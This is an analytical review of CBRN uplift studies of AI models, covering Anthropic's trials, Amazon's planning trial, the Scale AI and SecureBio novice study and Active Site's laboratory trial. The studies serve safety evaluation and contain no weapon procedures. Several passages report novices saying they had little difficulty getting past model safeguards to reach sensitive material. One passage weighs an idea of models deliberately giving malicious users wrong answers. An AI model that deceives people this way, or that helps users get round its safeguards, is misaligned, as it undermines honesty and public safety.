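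Some weaknesses reported in these cards would matter more over several weeks than in one answer. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 lost track of constraints in long sessions, gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, and recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors. Anthropic expects better prompting and software to fix much of the problem with constraints. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into later work. Such persistent errors would make repeated attempts much less useful to a novice.

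One automated test came closer to measuring what a model can do with earlier results. Anthropic gave its models a harmless task of designing RNA sequences, then had them try again with eight earlier attempts and their scores. Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure. However, for the second version Anthropic also raised the limit on tool use from two hours to 24 and doubled the amount of text the models could process, so some of the gain may have come from working longer. The scores also gave much clearer feedback than a novice would get from a failed experiment.

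Anthropic's human trials grew from about two days to 16 hours over three or four days, and then stayed at that length. In the September card, Anthropic acknowledges that tests with fixed time limits may miss what happens in real research, and describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. It relies on reports from experts and non-experts for the remaining evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urges the company to enlarge its human trials and arrange independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help, since results from groups of six to twelve people can vary a lot by chance, but 16-hour trials still wouldn't show what happens in the third week of a collaboration.

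### Amazon's trial of 527 participants

The largest planning trial so far came in July 2026. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested a model before its release. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the trial covered all four. The paper counts 527 "red teams", but each seems to have been one person. (The group sizes in its results table add up to 531, which the paper does not explain.)

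Participants had some relevant education but were not experts. For the biological tasks, for instance, they needed at least one university-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The researchers gave each participant a fictional attacker, a target, a weapon type and a budget, so nobody had to make those choices for themselves. Within each domain they divided people into three groups of roughly 45:

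- The control-only group planned for six hours using the internet.
- The treatment-only group planned for six hours using the model.
- The crossover group planned for six hours using the internet, then returned for a second, four-hour session to revise the plan using the model.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan, and others joined when the scores were far apart. Staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" that would have revealed the model's involvement.

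Gupta and colleagues told the technical graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, so they should not mark a plan down for using short bullet points if its author could probably have added the detail. The instruction is sensible, but graders then have to guess what extra time would produce. It may also hide some of the model's help, because models are good at producing detail quickly and graders who overlook missing detail will give less credit to plans that include it.

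The model counted as providing "material uplift" in a domain only if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its full scale and the rise was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This had to hold both for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who revised one. Only the radiological domain qualified. The chemical plans improved on some operational measures when people revised them, but not on technical ones, and the biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. With about 45 people in each group, such a strict rule could easily miss a moderate effect.

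The quality of the model's instruction was a poor predictor of uplift. Experts rated it as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, but only one of those domains showed material uplift. Testing the model's output alone would have suggested a similar risk in both.

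The researchers also tested whether the plans were reliable enough to work by comparing them with past plots. Experts put the chance of successful delivery at 11% for the chemical plans, below the historical standard of 55%, and at 23% for the radiological plans, above the standard of 7%. But the radiological standard comes from only 42 past plots, three of which reached the point of use. A standard that low is easy to pass, and the test does not compare people with and without the model, so the radiological finding depends mainly on the comparison between groups.

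In response, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, its effect on improving an existing plan. They measure generative uplift by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had only the internet on the first day, and revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's second version of its plan with the first.

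Revision seems closer to weeks of returning to a model, because people come back to earlier work. But the comparison has no control arm in which people revised a plan using only the internet, so an improvement on the second day might come from the model, from four more hours, or from rereading the plan the next morning. The measure should therefore overstate the model's effect. This strengthens the finding that revision brought no material uplift in most domains, at least for this model over a few hours.

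The graders' estimates for plans written with the model's help suggest that the two kinds of work differ. The percentages below are the graders' average estimates of the chance of successful delivery (for the nuclear tasks, of delivering the material).

| Domain | Technical experts: written with the model | Technical experts: revised with the model | Operational experts: written with the model | Operational experts: revised with the model |
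|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Operational experts thought that revised plans were more likely to succeed in three of the four domains. Technical experts saw almost no difference, except that they preferred the radiological plans written with the model from the start. The revised plans took ten hours and the others six, so the extra time might explain the operational gain. It cannot explain why technical experts rated the revised radiological plans lower. Perhaps people who already had a plan asked the model to polish it rather than find a better approach. If so, the plan a person starts with limits how much a second session can help, but the study did not test this.

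Conversations with the model were also short. The trial produced 6,829 conversations for 353 plans, or about 19 per plan. They contained 27,766 prompts and responses, an average of about two prompts and two responses per conversation. Participants seem to have used the model much as they would use a search engine. That could be a sensible way to fill in a plan under time pressure, but it is very different from working through a problem together.

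No participant who started with the model used it again in a second session, so the trial cannot show whether help or early mistakes build up over repeated use. Testing that would require one group to use the model on both days and another to use only the internet on both days. Even then, participants would return with a draft, not with the results of trying it.

### A high score on a plan that would fail

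In Anthropic's trials, scores rose and the number of critical failures fell, but none of the plans would have worked. The gains may not matter yet, because if a single fatal error is enough to stop an attack, a plan with four is no more dangerous than a plan with eight. Alternatively, the plan with four errors may be much closer to working, and someone with time might find and fix them.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on whether people can try again. Suppose each of the 18 possible critical failures in the virology trial is equally likely and independent. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 then means a person avoids each failure 76% of the time, and avoids all 18 about 0.7% of the time (0.76¹⁸). Now suppose the person gets a second, independent try at whatever went wrong.

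| Model | Average critical failures | Chance of none, one try | Chance of none, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 8.36 | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 0.09% | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% | 35% |
| Anthropic's 2026 benchmark | 1.8 | 15% | 83% |

On one try, all three models look nearly useless, and a trial with a dozen participants would almost certainly find no complete protocol. With a second try, about 1 person in 80 would succeed at 8.36, compared with about 1 in 3 at 4.3. So a written trial could correctly find that every plan would fail and still greatly understate what the same people might achieve over several weeks.

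But the second column of percentages is probably far too high, because it assumes that people learn exactly which step failed and that the model does not repeat its mistake. Errors may also cluster on a few steps that nearly everyone gets wrong. If errors were independent, about four of the twelve people using Mythos Preview should have had three critical failures or fewer, but at most two did. With so few people that is only a hint, but the five runs without a person also suggest clustering, since all of them had between three and five failures.

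The calculation also covers only the written plans. Anthropic notes that even a protocol with a perfect score could be very hard to carry out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Neither company's trials can show how many of these errors a persistent person would fix, because participants never learned which errors the graders had found. Researchers could test this by giving participants the list of errors and letting them try again, with one group using the model and another using only the internet. Doing this with a weapon plan would mean helping people improve it, so a harmless procedure of similar difficulty would be better.

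## Novices with up to 13 hours and several models: the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Few of the planning trials scored both the model alone and the people using it, so they give little idea of whether a quick automated test would have predicted how those people did. A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues allows that comparison. The team came from Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers), the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities. They gave questions from existing benchmarks to novices with AI, novices with only the internet, and models alone. They also had experts' scores for four of the eight sets of questions.

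### Who took part and what they did

The study had 57 participants. Ten came from outside science and engineering, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months they worked through six sets of questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could write Python code. Each worked either only with AI or only without it, on the two sets that required coding.

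All participants could search the internet, and those given AI could also use several leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now more than a year old. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of the messages. In 37.5% of the tasks done with AI, participants used Gemini's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes a report.

The six question sets had 206 questions in total. In three of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, people had to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. They had up to 90 minutes per question on these three tests and on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical research skills. They had four hours per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, and six hours per question on World Class Biology.

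The coding sets took longer. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) had three tasks of up to five hours each. Long-Form Virology was a single design exercise on a computer. Participants spent two hours reading a scientific paper and then had up to eleven hours for six linked parts, which adds up to the 13 hours given in the study's abstract.

Every half hour, participants wrote down their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. The procedure gave them no feedback on whether a guess was right.

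### Four times as accurate, from a low base

The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, since the adjusted accuracy rates were about 5% and just over 17%, and their odds differ by a factor of about 4. The absolute gain was 12 percentage points.

The results varied a lot between sets. A dash in the table marks a value that appears only in a chart or that nobody collected.

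| Task set | Time limit per task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | — | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | — | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | — | 42.2% | 60.5% | — |
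| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | — | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | — |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | — | — |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | — | — |

Novices with AI beat the control group on seven of the eight sets, all except Long-Form Virology. On one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, nobody in either group scored above zero.

The large ratios are partly due to the scoring. On the tests with several true statements, an answer counted only if the whole selection was right. Random guessing on a question with four statements is right about 6% of the time, and much less often on longer lists. The control group scored 5.1% on the virology test, so some of its correct answers may have been luck. The people with AI also did better when Zhang and colleagues measured how many changes each answer needed to become correct, which gives credit for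 near misses.

The novices' 17% is a high score for beginners on questions like these. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes the virology test's developers, who report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. SecureBio's Ben Mueller puts the expert score on World Class Biology at under 15%. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from an AI model, objects that the fourfold gain sounds impressive but competence stayed low, which is a fair criticism of the headline.

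### The comparison with experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but scored lower than them on the molecular biology test. The experts could use anything except language models and their colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on the three tests in the table that have expert scores. Any benefit of the extra time is therefore counted as a benefit of AI. Novices without AI barely improved with more time, but experts know what to look up and could probably have made much better use of another hour.

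The samples were also small. On the virology test, novices with AI outscored the experts by 5.5 points, a lead that could easily be chance. If each of the 60 questions received two answers from these novices, their score has a standard error of about 4 points, before counting any uncertainty in the experts' score. The data do support a weaker but still striking claim, that people with no training in biology, using 2025 models, scored in the same range as specialists who worked quickly and without AI.

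### Why models alone often did better

On the molecular biology test, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the novices got about 70% of the models' standalone score. These results give synergy ratios, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose them, of about 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A trial of medical advice found a similar gap between models alone and the people consulting them.

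Participants with AI could have pasted each question into a model and copied out the reply, and about 80% did ask for a direct answer at some point. But 83% also tried to check what the models told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. These novices could tell from cross-checking that something was wrong, but often not which answer to keep. On one virology question, Claude accepted an option that Gemini rejected, and the participant had to do outside research to settle it.

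Under all-or-nothing scoring, a novice who accepts a model's entire selection and then changes one item can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose novices who departed from the standalone answer were right 5 to 10% of the time, the control group's success rate on the virology and pathogen tests. A score of 25% on the molecular biology test would then mean that they gave the standalone answer in only about 40 to 45% of cases. In the rest, they would have used a weaker model, asked the question differently or overruled a good answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that too little reliance may partly explain the shortfall.

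Part of the gap comes from how the comparison works, though. It uses the model that scored highest on each question set, but participants had to choose a model without knowing which one that would be. Novices matched the average model on the pathogen test. The researchers also prompted each model in a fixed format that specified the kind of answer to give, and novices' own prompts may have been vaguer.

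On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with access to models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. The set had 18 questions, each answered by one participant, so the novices got five right and the best model's score is equivalent to just under four. A few participants also found questions from this set posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

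Long-Form Virology shows another way a standalone score can mislead. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. The models' average standalone score was lower than the novices' score, even though the novices had gained nothing from AI. Refusals reflect a model's safeguards, so averaging them with real answers gives a score that measures neither safeguards nor ability.

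### What the half-hourly guesses show

On the three tests with several true statements, people with AI were closer to the correct answer than the control group at the first checkpoint and at every later one. Their scores continued to improve on most sets, including World Class Biology, the pathogen test and the ABC-Bench task in the table, while the control group's scores stayed largely flat. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, writes in its summary that the advantage generally persisted and often grew as people spent longer on a task.

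In the calculation with invented figures, more attempts let people without AI catch up, so the ratio shrank. That did not happen in this study, probably because participants never learned whether a guess was wrong. The control group could use extra time to read more but not to learn from failed attempts, and some could not understand what they read. One person without AI wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. A third hour of searching may help such a person very little, whereas a model can keep simplifying the material.

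It is harder to say when the help levelled off. Participants could stop once they felt they were getting nowhere, so those still working at the later checkpoints thought they were making progress. If the later averages include only those people, some of the rise comes from the others leaving. The checkpoints may also have helped, because committing to an answer every 30 minutes gave participants a regular reason to reconsider it.

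The only task on which AI clearly stopped helping was the longest one, Long-Form Virology. The scores of people with AI fell slightly over time, and the control group had a higher running total throughout.

People with AI were more confident than the control group at every checkpoint and somewhat better at judging when they were right. But when they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Misplaced certainty loses a mark on a test, but over several weeks of work it would also keep people from going back to check their wrong answers.

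Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible safeguard, arguing that a plausible but wrong answer could put off a malicious user more effectively than a refusal, which is easy to recognise and prompts the person to look elsewhere. *Novice Uplift?* considers this the most useful idea in the paper. It remains a conjecture, since the study had no condition in which models deliberately misled people. Because the study included no feedback, it also cannot show whether such an answer would waste a month of someone's time or mislead them only until their first failed attempt.

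### How much weight the design can bear

The results for six of the eight sets come from ten people. Each person alternated between using models and using only the internet, so differences in ability do not affect the comparison. However, something a model explained could help the same person on a later internet-only question, which would make the measured gain too small. The alternation also followed a fixed order, so the title of *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, loosely calls the study a randomised controlled trial.

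These ten people may be the most interesting part of the study for understanding extended collaboration. If every question had run to its time limit, each of them would have spent at least 80 hours on the tasks, about half with AI. Over two months, they might have become much better at questioning a model, or started to trust it too readily. Zhang and colleagues analyse progress within a task but not across those months, so the effect of long practice remains unknown.

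Participants may not have resembled the novices that developers worry about. According to Scale Labs, some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, and one person in the control condition mentioned relying on past laboratory work. This experience might have helped them do better than typical beginners. But the non-scientists earned $28 an hour with no reward for correct answers, so they presumably tried less hard than a determined attacker would.

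Two other complications look minor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the study, and the researchers let participants use it, as ordinary users could. Only 11% did, and it made no significant difference to the results. A few participants also found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers, and trusted them because nobody gained anything by cheating.

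Long-Form Virology is a more serious difficulty. It was the longest task, at 13 hours, and the only one of the eight sets on which AI gave no advantage. Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, which fits the five-hour task in the table but not this one. The results were also noisy, as people with AI did better on the fourth part and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. The human version of the sixth part left out a required instruction, so graders marked people on seven criteria and models on ten.

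Zhang and colleagues think the paper they handed out explains the lack of an advantage. Both groups started with the key source, so the exercise tested how well people could interpret it rather than whether they could find it. The models working alone had to find it and did so consistently, which suggests that finding sources is a large part of what AI contributes. A person with weeks to spend is more likely to find the right paper without AI than someone with less time, so a control group that already has the paper may be a closer match for that person than one that has to search for it.

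### Disputed safeguard findings

The abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* argues that this is unsurprising because only Long-Form Virology was sensitive enough to set those safeguards off. That claim goes too far, since the virology and pathogen tests also concern practical work with dangerous organisms. But much of the material was harmless, and the blog is right that the abstract makes too much of the figure.

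The 89.6% figure has other weaknesses. It counts everyone whose written notes gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, including any who had trouble but didn't mention it. A language model labeled the notes, and it recorded a model's refusal for 22% of the control group, although that group had no model. The percentages in the same table fit a total of 77 people with AI, but the whole study had 57 participants. The analysis may have counted people more than once, perhaps once for each task set.

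The paper's suggestion that AI helped mainly by correcting major errors relies on the same automated labelling. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such corrections appeared in 37 percentage points more of the responses written with AI, with an interval from about 6 to 67 points. Yet only 17% of participants with AI made even one such correction. Only 12% of participants chose error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts.

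*Novice Uplift?* also points out a missed opportunity. The researchers offered several models because a real attacker could use several, but they did not examine whether people divided their questions among the models or switched after a refusal, behaviors that a test of one model cannot detect.

### What a standalone score can predict

In this study, testers could not have predicted how well novices would do with AI by adjusting the models' scores on short automated tests by a fixed amount. Novices with AI reached half of the models' standalone score on one test, roughly matched it on another, and beat it on two sets where refusals or tiny samples distort the comparison. A standalone score seems to best predict what someone would achieve if they had a well-written question and copied the model's answer unchanged. The novices had well-written questions and still scored below the models on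 several sets.

Someone attempting real harm would also have to work out what to ask, which could leave them further behind the standalone score. Over weeks, though, they could bring results back to the models, which no participant in this study could do. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Seth Donoughe, a co-author who led SecureBio's AI group, argues that measuring the model alone can mislead, and that controlled uplift studies "will overestimate performance in some ways, and badly underestimate it in others".

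These results don't extend to physical work. According to Epoch AI, the virology test often draws on tacit knowledge, but its questions come with a written description of the problem. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter, describe them, and then follow the advice by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* treats this study as a measure of knowledge and reasoning, and contrasts it with the eight-week laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly raise the share of people who finished the whole workflow.

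The size of that gap is disputed. Donoughe writes that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, though he calls this an open empirical question. If he is right, high scores on written troubleshooting questions should eventually carry over to the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a test to separate design skill from hands-on skill, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. If the novice then received the results and could try again, the test would also be the first of these designs to combine AI's strength on paper with real feedback.

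## Eight weeks in a laboratory: the Active Site trial

Testing whether a model can help someone with practical laboratory work requires a laboratory, safe materials and people willing to spend days or weeks there. Anthropic and a US government laboratory each ran a small pilot. The research non-profit Active Site then ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

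### Two small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran its pilot with eight people, who carried out basic laboratory procedures with either a version of Claude or only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but even the people without a model did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund Active Site's trial.

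Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried over three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. None had done this kind of work before. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

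On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it, a risk ratio of 3. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and the ratio fell to 1.3. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the control group, but its results table shows two.) A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the protein.

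The falling ratio matches the invented calculation in which extra attempts let people without AI catch up. But if ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have produced a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. When people got stuck, an expert also gave them brief guidance before they tried again, so the control group may have caught up partly because of the expert's help.

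The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and its instructions repeatedly mentioned a red button that the equipment didn't have. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that a confident mistake like this can waste hours in a laboratory. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

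Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because people could mostly complete it without AI. They recommend tasks that few or no people can finish unaided, divided into segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Active Site's trial had separate tasks and gave participants very little guidance. Its main goal proved too hard, since hardly anyone in either group reached it.

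### What the participants had to do

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects, but 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

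Everyone first had four hours of general training in using language models. People in the LLM group could then use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and switch between them. The organisers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later said they had used AI at least once, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

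There were five tasks, based on the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but using only low-risk materials:

- a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, which meant assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

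The trial's main measure was the share of people who completed the "core sequence" of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure themselves, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. This is the first trial described so far that counts as extended collaboration, because participants could bring laboratory results back to a model day after day.

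Participants knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code numbers and went by pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff intermingled the two groups' samples before testing them.

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and wrote their analysis code before learning who had used AI. They changed one threshold after the trial, cutting the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original because they had supplied too little starting material. They still did not know at that point who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

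### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the effect of models might be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Many experts had expected the trial to find more uplift from AI. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, discusses the results in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that the trial's results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk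 moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts.

The results for the separate tasks, reported by Hong and colleagues and in Active Site's summary, look better for the models. For each task after the warm-up, the researchers defined a partial result in advance as a milestone.

| Task | Milestone: internet only | Milestone: with LLMs | Success: internet only | Success: with LLMs | Risk ratio for success (95% interval) |
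|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | — | — | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 64% | 75% | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 24% | 29% | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 9% | 18% | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | — | — | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

People with models succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025).

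That result compares only regular attenders, so it could be biased if access to an LLM made some people more likely to stay after random assignment. This probably did not happen, because almost equal numbers dropped out of the analysis, 13 from the LLM group and 12 from the control group.

The choice of test matters more. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from AI; two-sided tests would roughly double the P-values. They also made no correction for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which the cell culture result would not meet. Models probably did help with cell culture, but calling the result "significant" overstates the evidence.

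Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks and accounted for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, according to the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. It also estimated about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, higher than the observed ratio of 0.79, because it used everyone's results on all the tasks instead of relying on the nine people who completed the sequence.

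The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the 1.4 as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but that number is a ratio of final success rates.

The upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large effect unlikely on tasks like these, but it may not apply to much harder ones. Without AI, 78% of people passed the warm-up, so no model could have raised the ratio there above 1.3. The maximum in cell culture was 1.8. The ratio could go higher on a task that almost nobody could do without AI.

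### More progress, but no more finishers

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22, all but the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, without explaining the difference.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who completed a task counted at every step leading up to it, so one able participant could put a group ahead at five or more steps. Seven of the 22 steps recorded only that someone had started a task or asked for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. People with models first requested cloning materials sooner than the control group did, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

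A better summary is the probability, estimated separately for each task, that AI users tended to get further. It ranged from 81% to 96%. These results suggest that models helped people start and move through the early stages, which is useful to a novice who might otherwise never begin.

In cloning, this early advantage did not last. Twenty-two people with models and 18 without them reached the milestone of producing at least one acceptable piece of assembled DNA. Success required two such pieces, both without errors. Fourteen of the 18 in the control group went on to succeed, compared with 12 of the 22 with models. If the two groups had been equally likely to succeed from that point, the control group would have done at least this much better about 11% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance.

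It also fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the chat records, where models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. A person can make a lot of progress with mostly correct advice, but the last step of this task allowed almost no errors.

Cloning has remained difficult for newer models. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable plan in 135 of 500 attempts, and two-thirds of its failures came at the design stage. The benchmark had no person to notice mistakes, and its tasks differ from the trial's, in which participants chose from ready-made pieces of DNA. Still, the results suggest that the models' trouble with cloning in 2025 was not only due to novices asking bad questions.

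The main outcome also counted only people who succeeded at every task it covered. The percentages in the table correspond to 14 people with models who produced the virus and 12 who completed the cloning, but only four who did both. In the control group, nine produced the virus, 14 completed the cloning, and five did both. If everyone who produced the virus had first passed cell culture, as the rules required, 22 people with models completed at least one of these two hard tasks, compared with 18 without them.

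With numbers this small, a few people can reverse the result. If two more people in the group with models and one fewer in the control group had finished the core sequence, the ratio would have been about 1.5 instead of 0.79. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result when only about 6% succeed. The low success rate left the trial with much less power than its designers had planned.

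Nine people in the whole trial completed all three core tasks. Given the success rates in the table, only two or three would have done so if success on one task had been unrelated to success on the others. The excess probably arose because some participants were more capable, and because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production.

Milestones can also be misleading. Fourteen people with models succeeded at virus production, but only ten reached its milestone. The milestone measured how many cells had taken up the DNA, while success measured how much virus those cells had produced, so some people produced enough virus without passing the supposed halfway point. This milestone therefore doesn't show how close someone is to finishing, and the milestone rate of 13% in both groups doesn't show that models were useless for this task.

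Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, so intermediate progress would matter even in a trial where few succeed. The cell culture results support this, since more people with models reached the milestone and more went on to finish. The cloning results count against it, because models were bad at the work that remained after the milestone, and an early lead helps only if the person can complete the remaining steps.

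### What changed over the eight weeks

Models also made people faster, at least in cell culture, where the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers calculated this from how long people went without succeeding over the roughly 53 days of the trial, counting those who never succeeded up to the end. The six days therefore reflect both more people succeeding and people succeeding earlier.

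Half of the LLM group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with models and four without. The LLM group also passed the warm-up in a median of two days and five attempts, compared with three days and eight attempts for the control group. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in speed for the three harder tasks.

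Saving time on an early task can help with later ones. Participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so someone who passed on day 31 had about three weeks left, while someone who passed on day 45 had about one. This extra time may partly explain why more people with models produced the virus. A test of cell culture alone would not measure that benefit, and neither would a test that gave everyone a finished cell culture for the next task. But the trial did not separate this effect from any direct help that models gave with virus production.

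Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the change reflected the limits of the models and not just the difficulty of the work.

Other explanations are possible. Most participants passed the warm-up within the first few days, and some had only recently started the harder tasks when they answered the week 2 survey. By week 8 they had spent weeks on tasks that included cloning, where the models were weakest. They may also have become better at noticing the models' mistakes. Opinions in the LLM group fell even though OpenAI had released GPT-5, which everyone in the group could use, two weeks before the trial ended. People in the group without models had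 no chance to see the models' mistakes, so they may have compared their own difficulties with an ideal assistant.

These opinions are a poor guide to how much the models helped, because people lost confidence in the models while the LLM group was pulling ahead in cell culture. They do suggest that people in a one-session study might rate a model as more useful than they would two months later. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think watching a demonstration may teach skills like sterile technique better than reading text.

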